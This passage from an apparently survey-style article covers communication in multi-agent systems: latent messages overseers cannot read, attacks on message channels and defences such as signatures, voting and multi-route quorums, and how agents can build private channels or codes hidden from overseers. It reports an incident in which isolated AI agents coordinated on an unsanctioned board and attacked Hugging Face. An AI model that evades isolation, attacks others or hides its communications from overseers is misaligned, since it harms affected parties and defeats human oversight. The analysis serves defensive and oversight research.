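Reported speed gains also need careful interpretation. Du and colleagues' headline gain, a 24-fold reduction from 9.19 to 0.39 seconds, compares short latent messages with full-length ones, not with text. The short messages had a success rate of 64.0%, about the same as ordinary text. In *LatComm* (2026), a receiver answered questions about an article three times as fast as with text, because another model had compressed the article once for all the questions. That experiment used multiple-choice questions and did not test a team of agents. In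 the survey *Beyond Tokens*, Liu (2026) warns against ranking such results across papers, because the papers use different hardware, models and definitions of delay.

Liu also gives the usual argument for latent messages, which is that one word or word fragment carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a single internal state can hold more than 40,000. These figures are capacities, and a receiver may use much less, as Zhang and Emu's results show.

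Even if agents gain from exchanging internal states instead of text, people can no longer read their messages. LatentMAS has a debug mode that converts an agent's internal states into text. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026), which builds on the same method, describes this as generating text probes in parallel. The receiver still acts on the internal states, so the text may omit whatever influenced the receiver. To trust the translation, an inspector would have to check that changes in the text match changes in the receiver's behaviour.

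Latent messages also require access to a model's internal states, so designers can't use them with models they can reach only through a text interface. Liu recommends text where people need to oversee the agents or where different organisations' systems must work together, and latent messages for intermediate steps that users don't need to see. But an overseer who wants to know how agents coordinate needs to see those intermediate steps.

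### Observing, sharing and predicting

Message logs also leave out what agents learn by watching each other. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, studied this with two language-model agents, a simulated human and a robot, on 1,000 household tasks such as moving plates to a kitchen. The agents could not send each other plans or requests. The researchers switched three kinds of help on or off:

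- **Observing:** when the agents are in the same room, each receives a description of what the other is visibly doing and sees the objects that the other sees.
- **Sharing:** when they are in the same room, they pool what they know about the objects, with no label showing which agent a fact came from.
- **Predicting:** before choosing an action, each agent states what it expects the other to do next.

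The table gives the success rate, followed by the average number of simulation steps.

| Help given | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9%; 4,214 | 76.0%; 3,056 | 80.4%; 4,118 | 82.3%; 3,857 |
| Observing | 58.8%; 4,022 | 76.2%; 3,425 | 81.2%; 3,193 | 83.6%; 3,112 |
| Sharing | 54.3%; 4,914 | 76.9%; 3,041 | 79.9%; 3,081 | 82.2%; 2,951 |
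| Observing and sharing | 62.3%; 3,781 | 77.5%; 3,095 | 81.1%; 2,911 | 82.4%; 2,794 |
| Predicting | 55.0%; 4,243 | 72.9%; 3,648 | 76.0%; 4,304 | 75.2%; 5,486 |
| Predicting and observing | 56.6%; 4,017 | 72.5%; 3,019 | 79.1%; 3,453 | 78.4%; 3,927 |
| Predicting and sharing | 56.2%; 4,121 | 72.1%; 3,125 | 75.8%; 3,416 | 75.6%; 4,249 |
| All three | 57.2%; 3,890 | 72.8%; 2,849 | 78.6%; 3,107 | 80.0%; 3,551 |

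Observing a partner reduced unnecessary work for every model. For DeepSeek, the measure of unnecessary rearranging fell from 38.2% to 28.1%. Sharing knowledge cut Gemini's steps by 25% and DeepSeek's by 23%, with almost no change in success. The smallest model did worst when it had shared knowledge but could not observe its partner. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that this model could not connect unexplained changes in the objects to its partner's activity.

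Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. The researchers ran each combination only once, with a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than most of the individual differences. They think the agents committed too early to a guess about their partner and left work undone because they expected the partner to do it. The instructions for predicting also described the partner's tools, so prediction may not explain the whole effect.

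Prediction also made the agents' written reasoning look more cooperative. Agents mentioned their partner in 10% to 53% of planning steps without prediction and in 55% to 100% with it, but success mostly fell. Someone who judged coordination by these mentions would have preferred the worse teams. Some of the correct predictions only named what the partner was already doing. When the researchers accepted only the partner's next action as correct, accuracy in naming the type of action fell by more than a third.

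### Messages that nobody reads in time

Readable messages help an overseer only if someone reads them soon enough to act. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

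METR, which evaluates AI systems, began work at OpenAI on 29 July, more than two weeks after that period ended. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days there in total. One person reading 70,000 items at 30 seconds each would need about 73 eight-hour days. The investigators also had about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The material was missing a small fraction of the relevant communication, some of which was on other boards.

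An overseer who logged only approved channels would have missed the board. Even after finding the messages, an overseer still has the harder task of working out which ones mattered. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi and colleagues note that as agents' records grow longer and the agents depend more on each other, people can no longer efficiently trace a failure to the responsible agent and the decisive step. Replacement tests can help, but each one requires rerunning the receiver under the same conditions, so an overseer has to save those conditions while the agents are working.

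## What happens when messages are lost, altered or forged

A robot that updates its belief from a teammate's report relies on the channel as well as the teammate. It assumes that the report arrived on time, that nobody changed it, and that the teammate sent it. Any of these assumptions can fail on a tampered channel. The table lists six faults, roughly from easiest to hardest for the receiver to detect.

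| Fault | What the receiver can notice | Planning assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An expected message is missing | Both agents know which data they share |
| Delay | The timestamp is old | Messages arrive before the next action |
| Random noise | The checksum doesn't match | Reports are accurate |
| Alteration in transit | Nothing, unless the message carries a code that the attacker can't recalculate | The receiver gets the text that the sender wrote |
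| Forged sender | Nothing, unless the receiver can verify who sent it | Every message comes from a teammate |
| Compromised sender | At most a conflict with other evidence | Every agent shares the team's goal and follows the agreed policy |

A checksum is a short number calculated from the message. Random errors almost always produce a mismatch between the two, but an attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum to match.

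*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 197 works on the security of language-model teams. It distinguishes attackers who control a team member from attackers who control shared infrastructure, such as a router or a memory store. Cryptography can protect messages from compromised infrastructure, but it can't stop a compromised member from signing a false report.

### Loss, delay and noise

The coordinated attack problem shows that agents can't guarantee agreement over a channel that may lose messages, but a good plan can limit the damage from a lost message. In the one-step puzzle, a robot acting without messages stays put if it starts at the top right and otherwise goes to the bottom left. This plan fails only when exactly one robot starts at the top right.

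Suppose the robots also report their squares, and each report arrives with probability 0.9. They can keep the silent plan and depart from it in only two cases:

- A robot at the top left or bottom right goes to the top right if it hears that its partner is there.
- If one robot is at the top right and the other at the bottom left, each goes to the top left when it hears where the other is.

The first case has probability 4/16 and requires one report to arrive. The second has probability 2/16 and requires both. The team's average score is therefore 10/16 + (4/16 × 0.9) + (2/16 × 0.81), or about 0.95. If the robots instead chose a new meeting place after every exchange, they could miss each other whenever only one report arrived.

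Loss also makes silence less informative. In the earlier example where robot 1 reports a corridor only if it is blocked, silence on a perfect channel raises robot 2's belief that the corridor is clear from 0.8 to 1. If the channel loses one message in ten, silence raises that belief only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.98. If someone jams every message, the belief should stay at 0.8.

Delay is easier to handle if it has a known maximum and the agents' clocks agree. The agents can then count a report as shared only after the maximum delay has passed, so they still know which data they have in common, but they act on older information.

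Noise does little harm if small errors in a message cause only small errors in what the receiver does. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, trained agents to send messages that help to predict their own next observations. They then compressed the messages with the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Dropping the fastest waves shortens the message but loses some detail. For example, keeping the slower half of the waves turns the message (1, 2, 3, 4) into roughly (1.0, 1.9, 3.1, 4.0). Pina and colleagues report that the agents still performed well under heavy compression. But an attacker would target the most important number in a message, which compression does not do.

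### What one altered message can do

In the one-step puzzle, suppose an attacker knows where both robots are and can alter one of the two reports. If neither robot is at the top right, the attacker tells one of them that its partner is there. That robot then doesn't go to the bottom left, but the other does, so they miss each other. For every other pair of starting positions, there is also a false report that keeps them apart. The score falls to 0, whereas robots that ignored all messages would have scored 0.625.

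An attacker can time false messages to do the most harm, so knowing how often messages are false isn't enough for the robots to allow for them as they would for an unreliable sensor. A guarantee therefore has to hold whatever the attacker writes, assuming only a limit on how many messages the attacker can change.

### Voting over small groups of messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, introduced what they describe as the first defence with such a guarantee in multi-agent reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

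1. During training, an agent learns to act on its own history and k messages, picked at random from those it receives.
2. In use, it works out which action it would take for every possible group of k messages.
3. It takes the action that the most groups favour. If actions are numbers, such as speeds, it takes the median.

Suppose an agent receives nine messages and an attacker has forged two of them, but the agent doesn't know which. The number of groups of k messages without a forgery is the number of ways to choose k from the seven genuine ones.

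| Messages per group (k) | All groups | Groups with no forged message | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 58% |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 42% |

For numerical actions, the guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be clean, which is true for pairs but not for groups of three. If the attacker controls fewer than half the messages, k = 1 always works.

A clean majority isn't enough when the agent chooses from a list of actions, because the clean groups may vote for different actions. With pairs, the 21 clean groups might split 8, 7 and 6 between three actions, while the 15 groups with a forged message all vote for a fourth. The winning action must therefore have more votes than the largest number of groups that forged messages could affect. With pairs, it needs at least 16 votes, so at least one clean pair must have voted for it. If 16 of the 21 clean pairs vote for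 the same action, the attacker can't stop it from meeting this condition. With groups of three, the winner would need 50 votes, but there are only 35 clean groups, so an attacker who controls the other 49 can always keep every action below 50.

#### What the guarantee covers

When the condition holds for a list of actions, the agent takes an action it might have taken after reading only genuine messages, though not necessarily the best one. If the condition holds at every step and the other agents' policies are fixed, the agent's total reward is at least as high as in its worst run without an attack, where the messages it reads are chosen at random.

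For numerical actions, the guarantee is only that the chosen action lies within the range that clean groups produce. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car whose clean groups produce speeds of 40 and 50 miles per hour, which makes 45 safe too. But when steering, an action within the range can be unsafe. Suppose 10 clean pairs lead to passing an obstacle on the left, 11 to passing it on the right, and the 15 pairs with a forged message to going straight ahead. The median is straight ahead, so the car would hit the obstacle.

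The guarantee on reward is also weaker for numerical actions:

value under attack ≥ value without attack − (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ)

Here ε_R and ε_P measure how much the immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state can vary between actions in the clean range. V_max is the largest value any policy can have, and γ discounts later rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max can be as high as 100. If ε_R is zero and ε_P is 0.01, the formula still allows a loss of 99, so it guarantees almost nothing. It is most useful when genuine messages suggest nearly identical actions.

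#### What small groups cost

An agent that acts on two messages at a time can't combine what three teammates know. In Sun and colleagues' tests, using larger groups of messages raised rewards when there was no attack but gave less protection when there was one. The agent also has to run its policy 36 times per decision, once for each pair of messages. It can run the policy on a random sample of pairs instead, but then the guarantee holds only with high probability.

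The method also needs several teammates to have overlapping information. With nine messages, each one appears in only 8 of the 36 pairs. If only one teammate knows that a corridor is blocked, the 28 pairs without its message can outvote the 8 that include it. The team must have at least four agents, because protecting an agent against one forged message requires messages from at least three teammates.

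Sun and colleagues tested a defence based on pairs of messages with nine agents collecting food and with ten distributors managing stock. When one or two messages were attacked, the defended agents' rewards stayed close to those without an attack, while undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages. With three attacked messages, the defence's guarantee no longer applied, but defended agents still did better than undefended ones.

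Yang and colleagues note that guarantees based on the share of malicious members are incomplete if outsiders can join. In the example with nine messages, one extra fake member would make ten messages, three of them forged. Only 21 of the 45 pairs would then be clean, so clean pairs would no longer be the majority.

### Weighing messages by their reliability

Voting gives every message the same weight, even if the receiver has reason to doubt one. If a message says that a target is at a place the agent has just searched, the agent can suspect the message. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, use this kind of evidence. A neural network compares each message with the agent's observations and memory, and gives it a weight between 0 and 1. The agent then adds up its preferences for each action:

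total preference = own preference + Σ (weight of message × preference suggested by message)

A higher total makes an action more likely. Suppose a robot has no preference of its own, and a genuine message adds 2 to "go right" while a forged one adds 3 to "go left". If both messages have a weight of 1, the robot goes left 73% of the time. If the genuine message has a weight of 0.9 and the forged one 0.1, it goes right 82% of the time.

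Yu and colleagues report that their method outperformed three alternatives, including Sun and colleagues' defence, in three tasks and under four kinds of attack. But the network was trained to rate reliability using examples of two attacks, and it isn't guaranteed to recognise others. It was also trained to rate a message as reliable if the message favoured the action that the agent would have chosen without an attack. A true message can therefore be rated unreliable, so the weights don't reliably show which messages were false.

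### Attacks on a single receiver

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, measured how much damage an attacker with full knowledge of the system can do by altering messages to only one agent at a time. In their largest test, up to 20 simulated vehicles crossed four junctions, and each could only stop or go.

When the vehicles shared their full observations, they averaged 0.14 collisions per run without an attack and 22 under the most damaging attack, which struck at about three-quarters of the steps. Of two attacks that struck at about a quarter of the steps, one led to 13.6 collisions per run and the other to 0.17, even though both changed the victim's action at least 99% of the time. Since the vehicles had only two actions, the difference must come mostly from when the attacks struck and which vehicle they targeted. A defender who counts how often messages change an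 agent's action could therefore misjudge the danger.

Vehicles that chose from four learned messages were much harder to disrupt. Under attack, their average number of collisions rose from 0.16 to at most 0.67. But the comparison favours the learned messages, because the attacker could move a message by only 1 unit. Each message was a pair of numbers such as (1, 1) or (1, −1), which are 2 units apart, so the attacker could distort a message but not turn it into another valid one. An attacker who controls a relay could replace a message entirely.

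Some attacks also improved the agents' scores. In a navigation task with shared observations, attacks raised the reward from 1.56 to as much as 2.04. Standen and colleagues acknowledge that these results count against their assumption that the agents were well trained.

### Randomising when agents lose contact

If agents lose contact completely, they have no messages to vote on and may all make the same choice when they need to make different ones. *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) studies agents that each choose one site to cover. The team's score is the total value of the covered sites, so a second agent at a site adds nothing. "Compromised" here means that the agents can't see each other's choices, and it doesn't cover forged messages.

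The agents revise their choices one at a time, using the same temperature formula as off-belief learning. Here the estimate for each option is how much the agent thinks that option adds to the team's score. An agent that has lost contact calculates that amount as if it were alone.

Suppose two robots can cover sites worth 1 and 0.8, so the best possible score is 1.8. The table gives the long-run average score as a percentage of the best.

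| Sites available | Temperature | In contact | Out of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two good sites | Close to 0 | 100% | 56% |
| The two good sites | 0.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Two good sites and 100 worthless ones | 0.2 | 56% | 56% |
| Two good sites and 100 worthless ones | 0.1 | 98% | 65% |

Without randomness, two robots that are out of contact both go to the better site. A little randomness sometimes sends one of them to the other site, and barely hurts their performance while they are in contact. When there are many worthless sites, the same amount of randomness (the "temperature") makes the robots choose those sites too often. Lowering the temperature fixes this, but robots that are out of contact then both go to the better site more often.

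Hill, Collins and Brown prove that for any single problem of this kind, the designer can choose a temperature that brings the team as close as desired to the best score when the agents are in contact and keeps the score above zero, though possibly very low, when they are not. They also prove that no rule for setting the temperature guarantees a fixed minimum above zero across all problems. Under any rule, the score without contact can be arbitrarily close to zero if a problem has enough agents and enough nearly worthless options.

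In their example, one of 100 agents always covers a site worth 1. Each of the others can go there too, cover a site of its own worth 0.75, or choose a less valuable option. When the agents are out of contact and choose without randomness, they all go to the first site, and the team gets about 1% of the best score. Choosing with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.107, raises this to about 10%, but the team loses 3% when the agents are in contact. The method suits agents that need to spread out. Robots that have to meet would do better with a fixed meeting place.

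### Relays between language models

Language-model agents often send messages through a relay, such as another company's gateway or message broker. TLS, the usual protection for internet traffic, encrypts the connections from sender to relay and from relay to receiver, and protects both from tampering by outsiders. But the relay decrypts each message before passing it on, so it can read and change the text.

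An end-to-end digital signature lets the receiver detect whether a relay between the agents has altered or forged a message. The sender calculates the signature from the message and a private key, and the receiver checks it with the matching public key. The relay doesn't have the private key, so it can't produce a valid signature for a different text. If the signed text includes a sequence number and the time, the receiver can also reject an old message that the relay sends again.

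If a receiver discards every message with an invalid signature, altered and forged messages are simply lost, and a planner can use the same fallback plans as for a lossy channel. The relay can still block messages, but it can't pass off a forged message as a teammate's. Signatures don't hide the text, though, and a compromised agent can sign a false statement.

Protocols for connecting agents offer some protection against forged and altered messages. Citing the A2A protocol, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) write in *MESA* that authentication can establish who sent a message and that nobody changed it in transit, but not that the message is true. Before relying on any protocol, a designer should check whether signing is compulsory, whether the signature covers each message or only the agent's identity, and whether it survives every relay.

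A signature can also disappear when an agent paraphrases a message. If agent B summarises a message from agent A for agent C, C can verify that B wrote the summary but not what A said. Yang and colleagues warn that even when each exchange is valid, the record of where a statement came from and who authorised it can be lost along the chain. If B forwarded A's signed original with the summary, C could compare the two.

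#### A quorum over several routes

Signatures require each agent to have a private key that it keeps secret and replaces from time to time. Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, offer an alternative for teams that can't manage keys. The sender uses several routes and the receiver accepts whatever most of them agree on. With five routes, it works like this:

1. The sender calculates a hash, a 32-byte fingerprint of the exact text.
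2. It sends the text and the hash over three routes, and only the hash over the other two.
3. The receiver looks for a hash that at least three of the five routes report. A route that fails to deliver counts as reporting nothing.
4. It accepts a text that matches this hash. If no hash has three reports, it rejects the message.

The hash has no secret key, so a dishonest relay can calculate a correct hash for its own false text. All the protection comes from the honest majority. If two routes are dishonest, the other three still agree, and at least one of the three routes with the full text is honest. If one of the honest routes also fails, no hash has three reports, so the receiver accepts neither the true message nor a false one. If three routes are dishonest, the receiver accepts the false text.

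In a test on programming problems, attacks never succeeded with one or two dishonest routes out of five, and always succeeded with three or more. Lun and colleagues point out that this result follows from the design, so it mainly confirms that the program works as intended. Without protection, attacks succeeded between 1.4% and 100% of the time, depending on the task, the software and how the agents were connected.

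Lun and colleagues also tested a language model that judged whether messages looked suspicious. It stopped nearly all attacks in the main tests, but with one software framework it also blocked up to 44.2% of good outputs. In a separate test with a commercial model, it used 35 times as many tokens as a team without a defence. MIRROR used no extra tokens because it doesn't interpret the text, but it sends more data and waits for more routes. They didn't measure the delay.

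The number of routes matters less than whether they can fail separately. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over each provider, independently of the others.

| How the five routes are divided | Chance that the attacker controls at least three routes |
|---|---|
| One provider carries all five | 10% |
| Three providers carry two, two and one | 2.8% |
| Five providers carry one each | 0.9% |

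Lun and colleagues therefore recommend that no single provider, region or administrator carry a majority of the routes. This can be hard to ensure, since two providers may rent the same equipment. Their experiments didn't test independence, because all the routes used one shared system. They also say signatures are better where a team can manage keys, since a signature reveals tampering even on a single route.

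### Finding the channels that matter most

Signatures and quorums can't detect a false report that looks honest, so a team may also want to check the content of messages. Checking every message is slow and blocks some good ones. Li and colleagues' method, MESA, ranks channels by how much damage a false message could do, so a designer can check the highest-ranked ones first.

The method averages eight rankings and needs no record of past attacks. Six rankings come from the map of which agents can send messages to which, and measure properties such as whether information can take another route. The other two come from test runs without an attack. In one, the designer removes a channel and measures how much the team's accuracy falls. In the other, the channel stays but carries messages with no information.

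Li and colleagues tested MESA mainly on customer-service teams that decide whether to approve requests such as refunds. One agent has access to the customer's records, another has access to the policy, and a supervisor relies on both. They put false information into one channel at a time. The most damaging fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks. The top 10% of channels in MESA's ranking accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for channels picked at random and 39.6% for the best possible ranking.

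They then added a detector that checks whether the receiver's other evidence supports a message, and replaces the message if it doesn't.

| Channels checked | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, picked at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 20%, ranked highest by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

The ranking got most of the benefit of checking everything, but about two-thirds of attacks succeeded even when the detector checked every channel. A better ranking can't fix this, because the detector misses most false messages.

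Attacks on messages between internal agents often did the most harm, but an attacker would first have to compromise an agent or intercept its messages. When Li and colleagues limited attacks to channels that an outsider could reach more easily, protecting the top-ranked ones lowered the attack success rate from 16.3% to 10.4% in teams with a central agent. In the other layouts, it fell by at most two percentage points.

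An attacker can also use a fixed ranking to work out which channels to avoid. With two channels protected, attackers who targeted the top three succeeded 9.2% of the time, while those who knew which two were protected and targeted others succeeded 58.3% of the time. Choosing the two protected channels at random from the top four reduced the informed attackers' success rate to 47.8%, but raised the rate for attackers who targeted the top three to 12.8%.

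These tests used sparsely connected teams, where a single channel may be the only source of some information. In a team where every agent could message every other, even attackers who knew which channels were protected succeeded only about 7% of the time. Like voting, this protection depends on the receiver getting important information from more than one source.

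## What happens when others can read the messages

Signatures show that nobody has altered or forged a message, but they don't hide its text. An outside reader may be an opponent who uses the messages to make the team fail, or an overseer whom the designer wants to inform. Plain language makes the messages easier for both to understand. If robot 1 broadcasts "Meet at the top right", an engineer can compare the plan with what the robots did, and an opponent can get there first.

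### When public messages don't help

In one game, two teammates and an opponent each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The team wins if the teammates choose the same bit and the opponent chooses the other. The opponent knows the team's strategy but can't see the teammates' private coin tosses.

If the teammates can talk privately, they toss one coin and both choose the result. The opponent can only guess, so the team wins half the time. If they can't talk, each tosses its own coin. They match half the time, and the opponent picks the other bit in half of those cases, so the team wins a quarter of the time.

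No other pair of independent choices does better. Suppose the teammates choose 1 with probabilities p and q. The team then wins with probability pq if the opponent chooses 0, and (1 − p)(1 − q) if the opponent chooses 1. The opponent picks whichever option gives the team the smaller chance of winning. The product of the two probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4.

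With public messages, the team still can't do better than 1/4. If one teammate announces "Let's both choose 1", the opponent chooses 1 as well. A longer conversation doesn't help, because each message depends only on the sender's private information and the earlier messages. By the end, the opponent has read everything that connects the teammates' choices, so those choices are independent given the transcript, and the limit of 1/4 applies.

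This argument assumes that the teammates don't already share a secret. Suppose both know a random bit that the opponent doesn't, and robot 1 wants to tell robot 2 which of two corridors is blocked. Robot 1 can send the true report if the bit is 0 and the opposite report if it is 1. Robot 2 can undo the change, but to the opponent both reports are equally likely whichever corridor is blocked. *Perfect Secrecy in the Wild* (2025) generalises Claude Shannon's result on when such secrecy is perfect. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for sending a secret by a public signal when the two parties have side-information.

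### An opponent hidden in the team

Private messages are harder to arrange when the teammates don't know who the opponent is. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem, which also arises when an attacker controls some computers in a network. In the paper's matching game, MP(n), a random draw makes one of n players the opponent, and only that player knows who it is. All n players then choose a bit simultaneously. The team wins only if every bit matches, including the opponent's.

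| Players (n) | Team's chance with public messages or none: 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ | Team's chance with private messages: 1/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 1/11 |

The result covers games with more than two players. With two, the formulas would give 1/2 without private messages and 1/3 with them, which is impossible because the team could ignore the messages. Private messages start to help at four players.

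When messages are public, the opponent talks like an honest player until the conversation ends. Given the transcript, the other players' bits are independent. If player j chooses 1 with probability pⱼ, the chance that they all choose 1 is the product of the pⱼ, and the chance that they all choose 0 is the product of the (1 − pⱼ). The opponent chooses the bit that the other players are less likely to agree on. As in the small game, the smaller product is at most 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, and the team reaches that value if everyone tosses a coin.

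With private messages, the players can use secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic procedure that lets them act as if a trusted mediator were present, provided that more than half of them are honest. The simulated mediator works like this:

1. It picks a random list of n bits in which all the bits are the same or exactly one differs.
2. It tells each player only that player's own bit.
3. The honest players choose the bits they were given.

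With ten players there are 22 such lists. If the opponent's bit is 0, 11 equally likely lists are possible. In nine of them, one of the other players has the only 1, so the team has already failed to match. In another, everyone has 0, and the team wins if the opponent also chooses 0. In the last, everyone else has 1, and the team wins if the opponent chooses 1. The opponent can't tell these last two lists apart, so it can prevent a win in only one of them, and the team wins one time in 11. With three players, the mediator's lists are all eight possible lists of three bits, so the mediator does no better than three coin tosses.

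Carminati and colleagues note that good strategies in such games are likely to use cryptographic protocols rather than anything like natural language. A designer who allows only public, plain-language messages in the ten-player game therefore limits the team to a 0.2% chance of winning, compared with 9.1%.

#### Ways around the limit

The limit on public messages applies only if the opponent can respond to them. Suppose the ten players choose in turn, without seeing each other's choices. After player 1 has chosen, player 2 publicly names a random bit, and every honest player from then on chooses it. If player 1 is the opponent, which happens one time in ten, its bit matches the named bit half the time. The team therefore wins at least 1/20 of the time using only a public message.

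A little shared information can also be enough. In another example from Carminati and colleagues, three players receive role cards, two for the team and one for the opponent, and then vote for a winner. If the team's cards are identical, the opponent can claim to hold one, and the team wins at most two-thirds of the time. If one team card is red and the other blue, everyone announces a colour, and the teammates vote for whoever announced a colour that nobody else did. The opponent can copy only one teammate, so the other always wins. The conversation is public, but the teammates' cards give them information about each other that the opponent can't imitate.

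The third workaround is ordinary public-key cryptography. Each teammate publishes a number calculated from a secret number, then combines the other's published number with its own secret. Both get the same result and can use it as a key. The proofs above assume the opponent has unlimited computing power. Against an opponent with realistic computing power, Carminati and colleagues note, players can build private channels out of a public one, as long as this kind of cryptography is secure.

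Agents can therefore create a private channel inside one that everyone can read. The log would contain the exchange of numbers, followed by text that the overseer can't decrypt. Trained agents may also develop their own code. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) describes a test task called Crypto, in which agents have to inform a teammate while telling an eavesdropper as little as possible. A code that works against the eavesdropper may also shut out the overseer, so a designer who wants inspectable messages has to control which keys and codes the agents may use.

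### How much a team can lose

The matching games are designed to make private coordination valuable. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) compares how a team fares against one opponent when teammates can talk privately before and during the game, only before it, or not at all.

In one of their examples, the opponent secretly picks an option, and a teammate called the spy sees the choice. The other teammates win only if they all pick the same option as the opponent. The table gives the results for two options and ten teammates besides the spy.

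| When the teammates can talk | Best strategy | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during the game | The spy reports the opponent's choice | 1 |
| Only before the game | All ten follow one secret coin toss | 1/2 |
| Never | Each tosses a separate coin | 1/1,024 |

Each extra teammate halves the chance of winning in the bottom row but leaves the other two rows unchanged, so the loss from silence can grow without bound as the game gets larger. If the opponent picks from m options instead of two, a secret agreement before the game gives only a 1/m chance of winning, while a report during the game still guarantees a win. The advantage of talking during the game over talking only before it can therefore also grow without bound.

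These are worst cases. Celli and Gatti also generated three-player games with a random reward for each outcome. In games with about 2,000 outcomes, talking during the game could in theory multiply the team's reward by more than 45, but on average it less than doubled the reward. Random games seldom require all the teammates to match exactly, so a designer can't estimate the loss from the size of the game alone.

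The spy example also doesn't need a secret channel during the game. Privacy helps the team only while the opponent can still respond usefully, and here the opponent has already made its choice. The spy could announce that choice publicly and the team would still win.

### What an encrypted message gives away

In longer tasks, the opponent can usually respond, and the team may have to decide at every step whether a message is worth the exposure. Kartik, Sudhakara and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Communication and Control Strategies for a Multi-Agent System*, model two agents and an opponent. Each agent has a local state that its partner can't see, such as its position, and all three see a global state that the opponent influences. At each step:

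1. Each agent decides whether to start an exchange.
2. If either does, the team pays a cost and both agents send their local states. The exchange fails with a probability that depends on the global state, so the opponent can make the channel worse.
3. The agents and the opponent choose their actions.

The team looks for the strategy with the lowest expected cost against the most damaging opponent. On an open channel, the opponent reads every state the agents exchange. The only private information an agent can then use is its current local state, which keeps the planning problem relatively small. With encryption, the two agents also privately share the states they last exchanged. Kartik and colleagues prove that the agents can forget all earlier exchanges without loss if the opponent can see which exchanges succeeded. Free encryption can't hurt the team in this model, because the opponent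 has less information to act on, but it makes the best strategy harder to compute.

Even with perfect encryption, the opponent sees whether each agent tried to communicate. In the earlier one-step puzzle, where an exchange lowered the score by 0.3, the best rule was for a robot to start an exchange only from the top right. If robot 1 starts one, an opponent who knows this rule can tell where it is without reading the message. If robot 1 stays silent, the opponent can rule out the top right.

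Robot 1 can hide its position by sometimes starting an exchange from the other squares too. If it does so with probability r, the opponent's belief that it is at the top right becomes

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75r)

| Chance of starting an exchange from another square (r) | Opponent's belief in "top right" after seeing one | How often robot 1 starts an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
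| 1 | 25% | 100% |

In the last row, the opponent learns nothing, but robot 1 starts an exchange every time. Kartik and colleagues note that a team without an opponent never needs to randomise in this way, but a team facing one can benefit from it.

Their results hold only if the team knows everything the opponent knows. The model doesn't cover an opponent with its own hidden sensors, which would be the normal case on a battlefield.

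### Sending changes instead of positions

Some teams of agents settle on a common answer, such as a meeting place, by repeatedly sending each other their current states. Maity and Mai (2024), in *Ensuring System-Level Protection against Eavesdropping Adversaries in Distributed Dynamical Systems*, show that this always reveals the final answer to eavesdroppers. Even an eavesdropper who picks up one message in a hundred will eventually intercept one sent after the states have settled.

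One proposal is for each agent to send only the change in its state since the last step. A neighbour adds up all the changes to recover the state exactly, so the team reaches the same answer as fast as it would by sending full states. An eavesdropper who misses some of the changes gets the wrong total.

Suppose a robot starts at 0 on a line and moves by 4, 2, 1 and 1, which takes it to 8. An eavesdropper intercepts each message with probability γ and counts missed changes as zero. Its expected squared error is

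(1 − γ)² × 8² + γ(1 − γ) × (4² + 2² + 1² + 1²)

With γ = 0.5 this is 21.5, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4.6. With γ = 0.9 it is 2.6, a typical error of about 1.6. If the robot had kept sending its position, the error would have fallen to zero in both cases.

The protection rests on several assumptions:

- The states settle down over time.
- The eavesdropper misses some messages, and whether it intercepts one message doesn't affect its chance of intercepting the next.
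- It fills each gap with zero or with a fixed multiple of its previous estimate of the change.

An eavesdropper who knows more about how the robots move might infer the missing information more accurately, and one who sees the robot arrive doesn't need the messages. The neighbours must also receive every change, because one lost message would leave them with a permanent error unless the robot sent it again.

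An overseer with a complete log can add up the changes as the neighbours do. The defence uses no secret key, so it fails once an opponent also has the complete log. Maity and Mai suggest combining it with encryption for stronger protection.

### Learning from the opponent's reaction

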